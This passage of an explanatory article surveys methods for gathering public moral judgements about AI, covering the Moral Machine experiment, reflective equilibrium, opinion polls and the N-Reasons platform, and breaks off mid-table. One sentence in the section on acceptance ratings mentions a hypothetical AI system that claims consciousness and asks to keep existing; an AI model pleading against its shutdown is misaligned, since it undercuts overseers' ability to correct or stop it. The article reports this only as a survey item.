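# Collective moral deliberation about AI through online surveys and public input

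## What these methods do and the ideas behind them

Collective moral deliberation about AI means asking members of the public how AI systems ought to behave and letting them weigh one another's answers and reasons. Researchers, governments and AI companies run these exercises, mostly online, with anywhere from a few dozen to several million participants. Formats range from opinion polls to moderated discussions, and the result may be a percentage, a list of statements with broad support, or a set of written principles for training a language model. Some methods borrow from reflective equilibrium, a procedure in moral philosophy in which a person adjusts general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together.

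### The driverless train

Suppose a driverless train will kill five people on the track ahead unless its software switches it to a siding, where it will kill one. This is a version of the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, and moral theories still give conflicting answers to it. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) compares these answers. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the well-being they produce, require the switch. Some deontologists, who hold that certain acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm, forbid it. A strict egalitarian should presumably toss a coin, since that gives each of the six people the same 50% chance of survival. A railway that wanted to follow moral theory would first have to choose a theory, which is part of the case for asking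 the public.

An isolated poll asks each person the question separately and records a yes or a no. If 70% say yes, the railway knows how common the view is and that no respondent swayed another, but it doesn't know why they said yes. One person may be counting lives, while another may think the railway is already responsible for both tracks because it built the siding. Those two could easily disagree about the next case.

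On a platform such as N-Reasons, each participant must also write a reason or select one that somebody else wrote, and can see the earlier reasons and their vote counts. A participant may find a consideration she had missed, for instance that the worker on the siding had been promised that no train would come. The railway receives a list of reasons and the number of votes for each. However, the answers are not independent, because later participants have seen what earlier ones thought. A reason may be popular because of its merit or because it gained an early lead.

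Unlike respondents to either survey, members of a discussion group of a dozen people can ask each other what they mean, object to the set-up (for example, by asking why the train can't brake), and change their minds as they talk. But the group includes very few people, and a confident speaker can sway the others. The views they express after discussion may also differ from what they would have told a pollster beforehand.

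### Judgements, preferences and acceptance

All three formats need to distinguish moral judgements from personal preferences, since the word "preference" is used for both. A moral judgement is a person's view that an act, rule or system is right, wrong, permissible or required, while a personal preference is what she would like for herself. Savulescu and colleagues describe a survey of about 2,000 responses on driverless cars in which 76% of participants said they would prefer vehicles to take the action that saves the most lives. People in the same research also rated how willing they were to buy different cars, on a scale of one to 100. A car that protected the buyer and the buyer's family scored 50, and one that would sacrifice them had a median of 19. A person can consistently think that cars ought to save the greater number and still want an exception for her own family. A manufacturer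 that treated the purchase ratings as moral judgements would therefore build a car that its customers think is wrong.

A second distinction is between a proposal's social acceptance, the empirical fact that people accept it, and its moral acceptability, the ethical judgement that it deserves acceptance. Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, argues that policymakers who look only at acceptance overlook ethical aspects of risk, especially when the risk crosses borders or generations. His test case is a nuclear waste repository shared by several countries. The host town's residents may accept the repository, but a survey cannot include the people who will live near the waste in 500 years.

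Better participation may not close the gap between what people accept and what is ethically acceptable. *Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems*, an exploratory study of three projects to reuse water for drinking, concludes that even an ideal participation strategy would not ensure ethical acceptability. *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting* gives racist and sexist policies as examples where social support has little or no bearing on whether a policy is justified. The morally better option can also be unpopular. If the 76% are right about driverless cars, the morally better car is one that few of them want to buy.

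### Reflective equilibrium

If popularity does not make a judgement correct, another test is needed to decide which judgements to rely on. The political philosopher John Rawls proposed one in an early paper, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He asked whether there is a reasonable method for deciding between competing interests, and modelled his answer on inductive logic, where a rule of inference is justified by how well it separates good inferences from bad ones.

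Rawls's procedure starts with competent judges, people of normal intelligence who know the relevant facts, listen to reasons, try to allow for their own biases, and can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. He required that a judge not measure the worth of an interest by "his own de facto preferences." He also refused to define competence by the principles a judge holds. He wanted to support principles by showing that competent judges decide in line with them, which would be circular if judges had to agree with the principles to count as competent.

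Next he picked out considered judgements, with seven conditions:

- the judge will not suffer for deciding one way or the other;
- the judge does not stand to gain personally;
- the conflict of interests is real, so hypothetical cases are out;
- the judge has looked into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a chance to speak;
- the judge feels certain;
- competent judges decide similar cases the same way at other times and places;
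- the judge has not reached the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle.

The last part is what he called an explication, a set of principles that would reproduce the considered judgements case by case if a competent person applied them consistently. Even one considered judgement that the principles contradict or cannot reach counts against them.

This filter is demanding. A poll about the driverless train would fail it because the case is hypothetical, and probably also because thoughtful people disagree on the answer. Later accounts are less strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* summarises the mainstream requirement as having the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide rightly. Philosophers still disagree about whether to require confidence. For example, someone with far-right commitments may feel hesitantly drawn towards equality,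 and a rule that excludes hesitant judgements would exclude the one most likely to correct his views.

Rawls named the method reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In his account, when a principle conflicts with a judgement, we may revise either one.

Norman Daniels, the philosopher who did most to develop the method after Rawls, gives an example of revising a judgement to fit a principle in the 2003 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. Many people first think that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race, since both traits look morally irrelevant. Then they notice that everyone ages, whereas race stays the same throughout a person's life. A rule that treats the old differently from the young, applied over whole lives, therefore need not leave one person worse off than another, but a racial rule must. Someone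 who finds this persuasive keeps the principle that people deserve equal treatment and drops the judgement that rationing by age always violates it.

The train example shows how a principle can give way to a judgment about a case. A woman says the software should switch the train onto the siding, because one should always do what saves the most lives. In a second case, there is no siding, and the only way to stop the train is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. By her principle, she should push him. After a night's sleep she still thinks that would be wrong, so she amends the principle to fit both cases: one should save the most lives, but not by using someone's body as the means.

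She has so far reached only a narrow equilibrium. Holmgren (2020), in *The Wide and Narrow of Reflective Equilibrium*, quotes Daniels's definition of it as an ordered pair of a set of considered judgements that a given person accepts at a given time and a set of principles that match them. Wide equilibrium adds a set of background theories and requires her to consider rival principles and the arguments for them. The utilitarian Peter Singer, for example, argues that the reaction to the footbridge is an evolved response to killing at close quarters and has no moral weight of its own. If she believes him, she may return to her original principle. Daniels adds that background theories must have independent support. If she bases a theory about using people as means only on her reaction to the footbridge, the theory adds no support for her amended principle beyond what the reaction already gave.

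The standing objection to reflective equilibrium, made by Richard Brandt, another utilitarian, is that making beliefs coherent produces only a coherent fiction if they had no credibility to begin with. Defenders answer that the wide version exposes prejudice to criticism from every available theory, and that Brandt's own starting point, people's desires after exposure to facts and logic, is shaped by the same upbringing as their beliefs. That seems a fair reply to Brandt, but it doesn't address the worry that the method rarely determines which belief should give way when two conflict. This may be the more troublesome problem for public surveys, because somebody has to make that choice on other people's behalf.

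### From one person to many

The reflection described so far is done by one person. Suppose a second passenger thinks it wrong to switch the train and wrong to push the man, and holds that one may never kill to save. His views are as consistent as hers. More reflection can remove contradictions in each person's views without bringing the two closer to agreement, because each works from their own starting judgements. Savulescu and colleagues therefore think people with different starting points are unlikely to reach any consensus this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry, Rawls seemed in 1971 to expect that everyone might converge on one wide equilibrium, but he had given up that idea by *Political Liberalism* (1993). He had come to think that free people with different experience, reasoning well about hard questions, end up with different philosophies.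 He hoped instead for an overlapping consensus, in which they endorse the same political principles for different reasons.

A majority's views can be inconsistent even when each person's views are consistent, so the majority can't simply be treated as a person. Suppose three people vote on three claims: that the train should do whatever kills the fewest people, that switching tracks kills the fewest, and that the train should switch. Ann accepts all three. Bill accepts the first but rejects the other two because he thinks the five people on the track could jump clear. Carla accepts only the second. Each of them is consistent, but the majority accepts the first two claims and rejects the third, which follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it means that someone must still adjust the group's views after the vote to make them consistent.

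Baderin (2017), in *Reflective equilibrium*, distinguishes between who supplies the principles and judgements and who reconciles them. On Daniels's account, the individual philosopher does both. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, who interviewed disadvantaged people and those who work with them, wanted the public to contribute both principles and judgements, and at times wrote as if the public should also share in the reconciling. David Miller looked to the public mainly for principles. Baderin instead proposes that the public supply judgements about cases, while the philosopher supplies the principles and does the reconciling.

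Baderin's main argument is that philosophers are badly placed to supply the independent judgements needed to test moral principles. A judgement can only test a principle if it did not come from that principle, but philosophers know which theory each case threatens and often have a career invested in one of the theories. Borrowing an analogy, she compares the public to the outside coders that laboratories hire to classify observations without knowing the hypothesis.

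Baderin argues that asking people for principles works less well than asking them to judge cases, because many have no principles on the topic, and those they do express may not match how they judge. She cites a study by Christopher Freiman and Shaun Nichols in which people rejected the principle that anyone deserves extra rewards for lucky talents, but when given two specific individuals who differed only in talent, tended to say that the more talented one deserved more. A poll that asked only the abstract question would therefore get different results from one that asked only about cases. Baderin finds the mismatch mildly encouraging, since it suggests that people respond to the case itself rather than applying a principle.

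She would start from the majority judgement when the public disagrees about a case, and give it less weight the more disagreement there is. She responds to the complaint that untrained judgements are sloppy by saying that researchers can control the conditions in which people answer and screen out those with something to gain. An experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and framing of cases also swayed professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect.

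The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this division of labour loses the mutual adjustment between principles and judgements. The woman who changed her principle at the footbridge could do so because both the principle and the judgement were hers. A survey respondent never sees the principle that might have made her take back her answer, so the philosopher can overrule her but can't change her mind. Showing participants each other's reasons is one way to restore some of the pressure to reconsider.

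Experts can also fail to make the adjustment. Baderin says that a philosopher who never revises a theory to fit public judgements is not serious about the method, and there is some sign that this happens. *The Vagueness of Integrating the Empirical and the Normative*, an interview study of bioethics researchers, found that many described reflective equilibrium mostly as moving back and forth between data and theory, and rarely mentioned being willing to change their principles.

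### What the answers are for

Baderin wants to use public judgements as evidence about what is right. Other people who commission surveys have different purposes, which they frequently don't state. *'Why Do You Ask?'*, a 2025 essay in *AJOB Empirical Bioethics*, distinguishes four functions that surveys can serve: issue spotting, messaging for adherence and social stability, substantive moral guidance, and procedural fairness.

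Issue spotting means finding problems that the experts had not listed. The Moral Machine, an online experiment that gathered over 40 million data points on driverless-car dilemmas, found a much weaker preference for sparing the young over the old in a group of mainly Asian countries than elsewhere. A manufacturer that sells the same car everywhere learns from this that it must decide whether to use the same program in every country.

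When public input is used for messaging, the decision has already been made. People in the car-buying research said they would be less likely to buy a self-driving car if the government mandated the kind designed to save the most lives. A government already committed to that mandate could use the finding to plan its explanations or subsidies. It would be misleading to call this a consultation on the rule, because the public's answers won't change it.

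Reflective equilibrium is used to draw substantive moral guidance from public input. Savulescu and colleagues hold that if people across many cultures judge that a car should spare more lives rather than fewer, that is some evidence that it should, unless the judgement turns out to rest on bias. In their CREP procedure, policymakers and ethicists check such judgements against several moral theories.

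Procedural fairness gives people a say because they bear the risk, whether or not their judgments are wise. A city might consult pedestrians for this reason before it licenses driverless taxis. On this view, it matters a great deal who takes part. The Moral Machine's volunteers were disproportionately men in their twenties and thirties. Savulescu and colleagues are not very worried about this, because age, sex and other traits hardly changed the answers. That is a good defence if the answers are used as evidence of what is right, but it doesn't address the unfairness to older women who will cross the same streets and were not consulted.

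This kind of fairness is relevant to legitimacy, the rightfulness of a decision or of a decision-maker's authority over the people affected. Savulescu and colleagues point out that in a liberal democracy, a law without public support can still be legitimate if the public had a part in the process that made it, for example by electing the legislators. Baderin leaves legitimacy out of her argument and treats reflective equilibrium as a way to find out what is right, not to settle who may decide.

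Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision was rightfully made. Surveys can measure this belief, but it may be mistaken. For example, a company could run a well-publicised consultation on its chatbot's rules without reading the results, and most of its users could still believe that it had considered their views.

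## Asking people one at a time: dilemmas, ratings and opinion surveys

A person who answers a survey alone gives her view before anyone else can sway it. If thousands of people separately give the same answer, a confident speaker or popular early comment can't explain the agreement. But her answer still depends on the options she is given, how settled her view is, and how she came to take the survey. Changing any of these can change the result, sometimes drastically.

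### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine website opened in June 2016 and went viral. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions that about 2.3 million visitors from 233 countries and territories made on the site.

A visitor sees two pictures of the same accident, in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed. In one, the car stays on course and kills one group, and in the other it swerves and kills a different group. She clicks on a picture to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?", and the next accident appears. She cannot answer "either" or "toss a coin". A session has 13 accidents, and she can play as many sessions as she likes.

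Software generates the dilemmas at random, within limits. In each session, two dilemmas test each of six attributes (species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status), and a thirteenth is entirely random. For an age dilemma, the software puts one to five people on each side and matches them, so that a boy on one side faces a man or an elderly man on the other. For a number dilemma, it makes two identical groups and adds characters to one. Every dilemma also varies who dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Awad and colleagues calculate that this allows about 26 million different dilemmas.

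The random draw lets researchers separate the effects of the attributes. Young characters are in the car's path about as often as old ones, and they break the law about as often. If visitors spare the young more often over millions of choices, age must be the reason.

At the end of each session, the website shows visitors how much weight they gave to each attribute compared with the average visitor. Anyone who starts a second session has therefore learned something about other people's choices, but not their reasons.

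### The average marginal component effect

Awad and colleagues measure each preference by its average marginal component effect, or AMCE. This is the change in a character's probability of survival when one attribute changes, averaged over all the other attributes. For age, it is:

AMCE(age) = average over *c* of [Pr(survives | young, *c*) − Pr(survives | old, *c*)]

where *c* stands for a combination of the other attributes, such as "crossing on red, in the car's path".

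An invented example shows the arithmetic. Every dilemma is a choice between one child and one elderly person. One is crossing on green and the other on red, and only one is in the car's path. This gives four possible dilemmas, each with 100 answers.

| Circumstances of the character | Survives if a child | Survives if elderly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| On green, outside the car's path | 90% | 55% | 35 points |
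| On green, in the car's path | 80% | 35% | 45 points |
| On red, outside the car's path | 65% | 20% | 45 points |
| On red, in the car's path | 45% | 10% | 35 points |

The 90% in the first row comes from a dilemma in which the elderly person was on red and in the car's path, so the 10 visitors who spared that person appear at the bottom of the next column. The four differences average 40 points, which makes the AMCE for age 0.40. The same answers give an AMCE of 0.30 for obeying the signal, because characters on green survive 65% of the time (the average of 90, 55, 80 and 35) and characters on red 35%. Age therefore affects this invented public's choices more than obeying the signal does.

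In the real data, the AMCE for age was 0.49. Since one side always dies, the younger side must have survived about three-quarters of the time. Only the preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were stronger. Savulescu and colleagues list the other six, from strongest to weakest, as sparing the law-abiding, people of high status, people of healthy weight, women, and pedestrians, and letting the car continue on its course.

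An AMCE measures an average effect across responses, but it is easily mistaken for a majority view. In the invented example, children survive 70% of the time, which gives an AMCE of 0.40. This could happen because 70 people in every 100 always save the child and 30 always save the elderly person. It could also happen because all 100 lean towards the child but choose the elderly person three times in ten because of other details. A carmaker would face a divided public in the first case and a fairly united one in the second. An AMCE near zero is also ambiguous, because it could come from general indifference or from two equally large camps with opposite convictions.

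### Countries and volunteers

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents. They calculated nine AMCEs for each country, put them on a common scale and used an algorithm to group similar profiles, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster combines Latin America with France and some territories once under French rule. Visitors from the Southern cluster had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger preference for women and for fit characters. The same clusters appeared among visitors who saw only the pictures and never opened the written descriptions, so translation is probably not the cause.

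The answers also follow known differences between societies. Visitors from countries with weak legal institutions were more lenient towards people who crossed the road illegally, and those from very unequal countries distinguished more sharply between high-status and low-status characters. Awad and colleagues regard such correlations as a good sign for the data, which came from self-selected visitors.

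The correlations support comparisons between countries better than the figures for any one country. Suppose that people who play an online game about car crashes favour children by an extra 0.1 everywhere. The ranking of countries would still be accurate, but every country's figure for favouring children would be 0.1 too high. The small effect of age and sex on the answers does not rule out such a shared bias, since the older women who took part were volunteers too. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word. The ethicist John Harris, quoted by Savulescu and colleagues, calls the work "useless".

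### Adding the option of equal treatment

Some visitors to the Moral Machine presumably thought that a car should ignore a person's sex. The site gave them no way to say so, although they could try to choose on other grounds. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to two groups and asked them one question about each attribute. The first group had to say, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The second group could also answer that cars should treat both equally.

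In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women. In the second, 97.9% chose equal treatment. These results are consistent if the first group was answering which sex a car should favour if it had to favour one, and the second was answering whether it should favour one at all. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every attribute except number, where people still wanted to save more lives. Bigman and Gray also imagine a survey that forces people to choose between black and white victims. Its result might reveal a bias, but it would not justify concluding that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

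In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine's creators object that the word "kill" appears in the first two options but not in the third, which makes equality more attractive. One could equally well describe the third option as a car that kills children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had already tried a less flattering version in a second study, where the third option was for the car to decide who to save and who to kill without considering personal features. Support for ignoring sex was still 92.6%, but for half of the attributes the share choosing equality fell by at least 16 percentage points, and a narrow majority, 53.1%, now wanted to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it.

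The reply also contains previously unpublished answers from the Moral Machine. After a session, visitors could set a slider for each attribute, with equal treatment at the midpoint, and 585,531 moved at least one. Equal treatment was the most common setting for sex, fitness and social status, even though visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas. But the age settings still clearly favoured the young, whereas about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally.

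Each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference based on her earlier choices, which may have biased her answer towards that estimate. The respondents also differed, since one study recruited roughly representative samples and the other relied on volunteers who had just made 13 forced choices. Together, the studies seem to provide good evidence that people do not want cars to consider sex, fitness or status, but they leave open whether people want cars to favour children.

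All these questions assume that the car can identify exactly who is in front of it, which Awad and colleagues concede is technologically unrealistic. Real image-recognition software produces probabilities, and somebody has to decide how to act on them. *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of software that assigns a 60% probability to empty street and 40% to a dog. Standard software picks the likelier answer, which implicitly treats every mistake as equally bad. If overlooking a dog is twice as bad as seeing one that isn't there, the expected loss is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for answering "street" and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for answering "dog", so the software should answer "dog".

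Chan and colleagues asked the public to set these costs. Between June 2019 and November 2020, participants in their online survey submitted 5,045 proposals for how severe different confusions would be. The proposals differed significantly between men and women, and between people answering as a passenger and people answering as someone outside the car. These differences were large enough to affect how reliably the software would detect pedestrians close to the car. Judging the severity of confusions is much closer to a decision engineers have to make than choosing whom to kill is.

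### Whether people repeat their answers

A survey that asks each question once assumes that respondents already have an answer and will still have it next week. Rawls expected a considered judgement to be, among other things, certain and somewhat stable over time. There is reason to doubt that survey answers about hard cases meet this standard. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which people gave unstable answers to the same moral scenario at different times.

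Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans to study how people reach such answers. They asked which of two patients should receive a kidney and had participants explain their thinking. Four changed an opinion during the conversation. Six were unsure of their judgements and said that more information about the patients might change their minds.

Twenty interviews cannot show how common this is in the general population, and the interviewer may have caused some of the changes by repeatedly asking for reasons. But the interviews do suggest that answers are unstable for more than one reason. A tired respondent may click on the wrong patient, which is noise, or someone who says that younger patients should always come first may learn from a case that makes her reconsider. Researchers can't distinguish noise from learning with a single round of survey questions, although only learning is a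 reason to prefer the later answer.

Noise has a limited effect on an average. Suppose one answer in ten flips at random in the invented example with the child and the elderly person. Children now survive 66% of the time instead of 70%, and the AMCE for age falls from 0.40 to 0.32, so the preference looks weaker than it is but keeps its direction. Learning is harder to correct for. If most people would change their answers in the same direction after thinking about a case for an hour, a survey of first reactions will miss that change however many people take part.

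### Whose answers count

Visitors' personal traits made little difference to their answers in the Moral Machine, but other questions about AI divide people according to what they stand to lose. In *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) studied one such question, whether an AI program should decide on welfare applications if it is faster than public servants but wrongly rejects more people.

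Dong and colleagues surveyed 987 Americans, a sample representative in age, sex and ethnicity, of whom 20% were claiming welfare. They described 36 versions of the AI program, which cut an eight-week wait by one to six weeks and made 5% to 30% more wrongful rejections. For each version, respondents marked a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). About half, chosen at random, answered for themselves. The rest answered from the other group's perspective, so claimants answered as non-claimants and vice versa.

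On average, Americans would accept a loss of 2.4 percentage points in accuracy to get a decision one week sooner. In all 36 versions of the program, claimants were less willing than non-claimants to use it, by an average of 5.9 points on the scale. Because claimants made up only about a fifth of the sample, the overall average was 1.2 points from the non-claimants' view and 4.7 points from the claimants'. An agency that based its program on the overall average would mostly be following the views of people who do not claim benefits.

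American non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI by 6.4 points, so they may not speak reliably for claimants. Dong and colleagues repeated the study in Britain with 1,462 people, nearly half of them on a benefit called Universal Credit, and this time paid a small bonus for each accurate guess. British non-claimants still overestimated by 4.2 points. Non-claimants who had once received other benefits, or who knew current claimants, were no more accurate than the rest.

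| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 987 | 1,462 |
| Share claiming benefits | 20% | 48% |
| Accuracy loss accepted for one week saved | 2.4 points | 5 points |
| How much less willing claimants were to use AI | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
| Non-claimants' error about claimants | 6.4 too high | 4.2 too high |
| Claimants' error about non-claimants | 4.8 too low | 0.9 too low (not significant) |

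The gaps are consistent but not large. When the program was as fast and accurate as public servants, British answers had an average of 45.4 and a standard deviation of 28.7, so the views of claimants and non-claimants must overlap heavily. The American study was also exploratory, as the researchers had not registered their predictions in advance. Still, a representative sample weights each group by its size, so a small group that bears most of the risk needs to be sampled and reported separately.

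### A national opinion survey

Many opinion surveys use simpler questions. A large recent example is the Anthropic Public Record. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, had the polling firm YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). YouGov drew respondents from its online panel and set quotas within each state, and the published percentages are weighted to match the population. The national margin of sampling error is 0.6 percentage points.

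Fifteen percent of respondents said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. The figure was 20% for both the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts. Seventy-one percent of respondents, including majorities in both parties, supported government involvement in developing and regulating AI. When respondents chose their top three measures for ensuring that AI serves humanity's interests, 47% included legal liability for AI companies and 44% included putting safety before growth.

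The format of each question also affects these percentages. Curing disease was the most popular hope, at 48%, and job loss was the most common fear, at 64%. Respondents could choose only three hopes from a list of 17, but they could flag any number of the 20 fears, and anyone who was at least "somewhat worried" counted. Anthropic itself says the two sets of numbers are not comparable, so the higher figure for job loss does not mean that fear outweighs hope.

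Such a survey is good for measuring how widespread an attitude is and, if repeated, whether it changes. It is much less informative about right and wrong. The 15% figure, for example, doesn't show who people think ought to decide how a company's product works. Someone may distrust the company and still think it has every right to decide, or trust it completely and think the decision belongs to elected governments.

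The questions about work measure how much AI people would prefer in their own jobs, which is a personal preference and not a moral judgement. The published results include no concrete dilemmas, such as whether a chatbot should keep a teenager's confidence when she says she is in danger. The 44% who want safety before growth did not have to say how much growth they would give up. A list of priorities contains no amounts, so it can't produce an exchange rate like the one Dong and colleagues calculated by varying the amounts of both speed and error.

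### Reasons that other participants never see

None of these surveys records why people answered as they did. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 people for their reasons. Each participant considered either five jobs that AI might take over or five personal health tools, and said whether each use of AI should be developed. They then completed two sentences in their own words, one giving their reason and the other saying what would change their mind.

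About 52% of respondents wanted an AI lawyer developed, compared with about 83% for AI technical support and 38% for an AI primary school teacher. Mun and colleagues used a language model to sort the reasons people gave, after checking it against 100 examples that people had classified. Most reasons weighed benefits and drawbacks, including 91% of those about technical support. Reasons that appealed to a rule, such as that a certain job requires a human, were most common for the teacher (30%) and the lawyer (22%).

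This is useful to anyone who has to respond to the public's objections. A developer might satisfy a critic who would accept medical advice from an AI system if it made fewer wrong diagnoses, but no improvement in performance will satisfy the participant who wrote that in a school "a human touch is 100% necessary". Because the participants wrote separately, she never read another's comment that an AI teacher could reach children confined to bed. We cannot know whether she would have kept her rule, made an exception or explained why a bedridden child needs a human teacher most of all.

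Who takes part affects the results more here than it did in the Moral Machine. After adjusting for other traits, participants who were not men scored 0.29 lower than men on a scale from −1 (should not be developed) to 1 (should be developed), which corresponds to about 15 percentage points.

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, studied a much wider range of cases with a simpler method. Each of their 589 American respondents judged 12 uses of AI from a list of 100. For each use, they ticked which of five qualities applied (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability), and later rated how acceptable it was. The shares of people who ticked each quality predicted the average ratings very accurately. The list also covered how people treat AI systems. Respondents found it highly acceptable to thank an AI assistant,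 but they also accepted shutting down a system that claims to be conscious and asks to go on existing.

Tick-boxes let researchers compare 100 uses, but respondents can only give reasons that the researchers have already thought of. Someone who objects to an AI judge because defendants deserve to face a human being has to choose between "unnatural" and "reduces accountability", and neither is quite what she means. The order of the questions may also affect the ratings, because a person who has ticked "dishonest" is likely to give a low rating a few minutes later, if only to be consistent.

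### Respondents who may not be people

Online surveys have always attracted some people who click through without reading. To catch them, Bigman and Gray asked their respondents in 2019 what day it had been yesterday and what they had eaten for breakfast. They also asked them to set one slider to 15, a second to a higher number divisible by 10, and a third higher still. They excluded 647 of the roughly 3,000 people in their main study for failing at least one check.

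Current language models can name the day, make up a breakfast and do the sum, so passing such a test is no longer good evidence that a respondent is human. Online panels usually pay for each completed survey, which gives some people a motive to let software answer for them. Eriksson and colleagues excluded participants whose answers a screening procedure had flagged as possibly automated. This removes the crude cases, but the number of flagged participants doesn't show how many automated answers went undetected.

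Answers generated by language models threaten small results more than large ones. If one respondent in 20 were a language model that always expressed trust in AI companies, a true figure of 15% would appear as 19%, and a sampling error of 0.6 points would not reveal the distortion. Contamination on that scale could also create or hide a gap as small as the 4.2 points by which British non-claimants misjudged claimants, but it could not turn a small minority in favour of equal treatment into 97.9%. Bigman and Gray, and Dong and colleagues, collected their answers before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the risk is greater for later surveys. Written reasons used to offer some protection because they took effort to fake, but language models now produce fluent ones in seconds.

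Some researchers deliberately replace respondents with software. Keswani and colleagues describe projects that trained models on Moral Machine data to predict the choices of individuals and groups. Typically, such a model estimates how much weight a person gives to each attribute, adds up the weights for each side of a new case and picks the side with the higher total. It can then predict her answers to any number of questions she was never asked.

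The kidney interviews suggest that such models can misrepresent how people decide. Half of the participants did not simply give an attribute more weight as it increased. A participant might ignore the number of years a patient has waited until it passes some threshold, for example. Others changed their minds or said they were unsure, whereas a standard model assumes that preferences are stable. A simulation of the general public also has the problem that Dong and colleagues found in averages, since a model that fits the majority well can be wrong about claimants and still look accurate overall. Awad and colleagues expected that people's preferences might change once self-driving cars had made such choices and killed identifiable victims. A model trained on answers given before then cannot show whether they were right.

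## Surveys that show participants other people's reasons and votes

Mun and colleagues' participants gave their reasons but never read one another's. Peter Danielson, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, worked for roughly a decade on online surveys that let participants read each other's reasons. In *Prototyping N-Reasons* (2011), he classed his main platform, N-Reasons, as a machine that advises people facing ethical decisions, as opposed to a robot programmed with an ethical theory.

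### NERD and its fictional advisors

N-Reasons grew out of an earlier platform, NERD (Norms Evolving in Response to Dilemmas). Danielson wrote in *A Collaborative Platform for Experiments in Ethics and Technology* (2009) that the aim was to reconcile cheap, large-scale methods with deep ethical engagement.

*A Web-based Instrument to Model Social Norms* (Ahmad, Bailey and colleagues, 2006) describes the first NERD survey, which had twelve questions about genetic disease. The survey's story was loosely based on events in Cyprus, where over 40 years a hereditary blood disorder went from a marginal concern to the subject of a screening programme for the whole population. In the first question, participants read that a significant share of infant deaths in their country were related to inherited disorders. They said whether they favoured a modest research programme that could save five more infants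 in every 1,000 births. Most questions had answers ranging from "Strong Yes" to "Strong No". Participants could add a comment but could not go back to a question they had answered.

Participants could click on five fictional advisors for help: a doctor, a politician who dealt with policy and costs, an ethics professor, an advocate for Yes, and an advocate for No. The survey cost about $8,000 and attracted 1,042 visitors in five months. Of these, 408 agreed to let the researchers keep their answers.

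A random half of the participants also saw a bar chart of earlier answers and the percentage of people who had consulted each advisor. The two halves gave broadly similar answers, and the chart had less effect than Ahmad and colleagues had predicted. But participants who saw the chart chose "Strong Yes" more often, consulted the advisors less and wrote fewer comments. This counts against the hope that people will think harder once they see each other's views. Some participants may have relied on the chart instead of the arguments.

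NERD's other weakness was that the researchers wrote all the advice. Ahmad and colleagues accept that nobody can write neutral questions or advice. They also noticed that the most popular answer was nearly always close to what the government in the story did next. The clear exception was a premarital screening programme, which 62% of respondents strongly opposed. Participants may have been responding to the way the story was heading, so the researchers planned a version with the government's decisions reversed to test this.

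*Survey-Based Discussions on Morally Contentious Applications of Interactive Robotics* (Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos, 2011) reports that the researchers had expected people to drop out if they had to give reasons, but found in an experiment that they did not. This meant participants could supply the arguments themselves, and the researchers could stop using advisors.

### One participant's path through N-Reasons

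The Robot Ethics Survey, which ran on N-Reasons from 2009 to 2015, had nine questions. The seventh was a version of the driverless train dilemma. *Surprising judgments about robot drivers* (Danielson, 2015) explains how participants answered it.

A participant reads a short description of the train and the people on the two tracks. She chooses Yes, Neutral or No to say whether the robot should turn the train onto the side track. To submit her answer, she must also write a reason, select one or more reasons that earlier participants wrote, or do both. Those earlier reasons appear in ranked order with their vote counts.

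Each participant has one vote, which the platform divides among the reasons they support. In this invented example, five people answer the train question in turn, and the three columns on the right show the running totals.

| Participant | What she or he does | "One death is better than five" (Yes) | "It should follow its program" (Yes) | "The man on the siding is innocent" (No) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
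| Dana | Writes the first reason | 1 | – | – |
| Eli | Selects Dana's reason and writes another | 1.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Farah | Writes a reason for No | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Goran | Selects both reasons for Yes | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hana | Selects Farah's reason | 2 | 1 | 2 |

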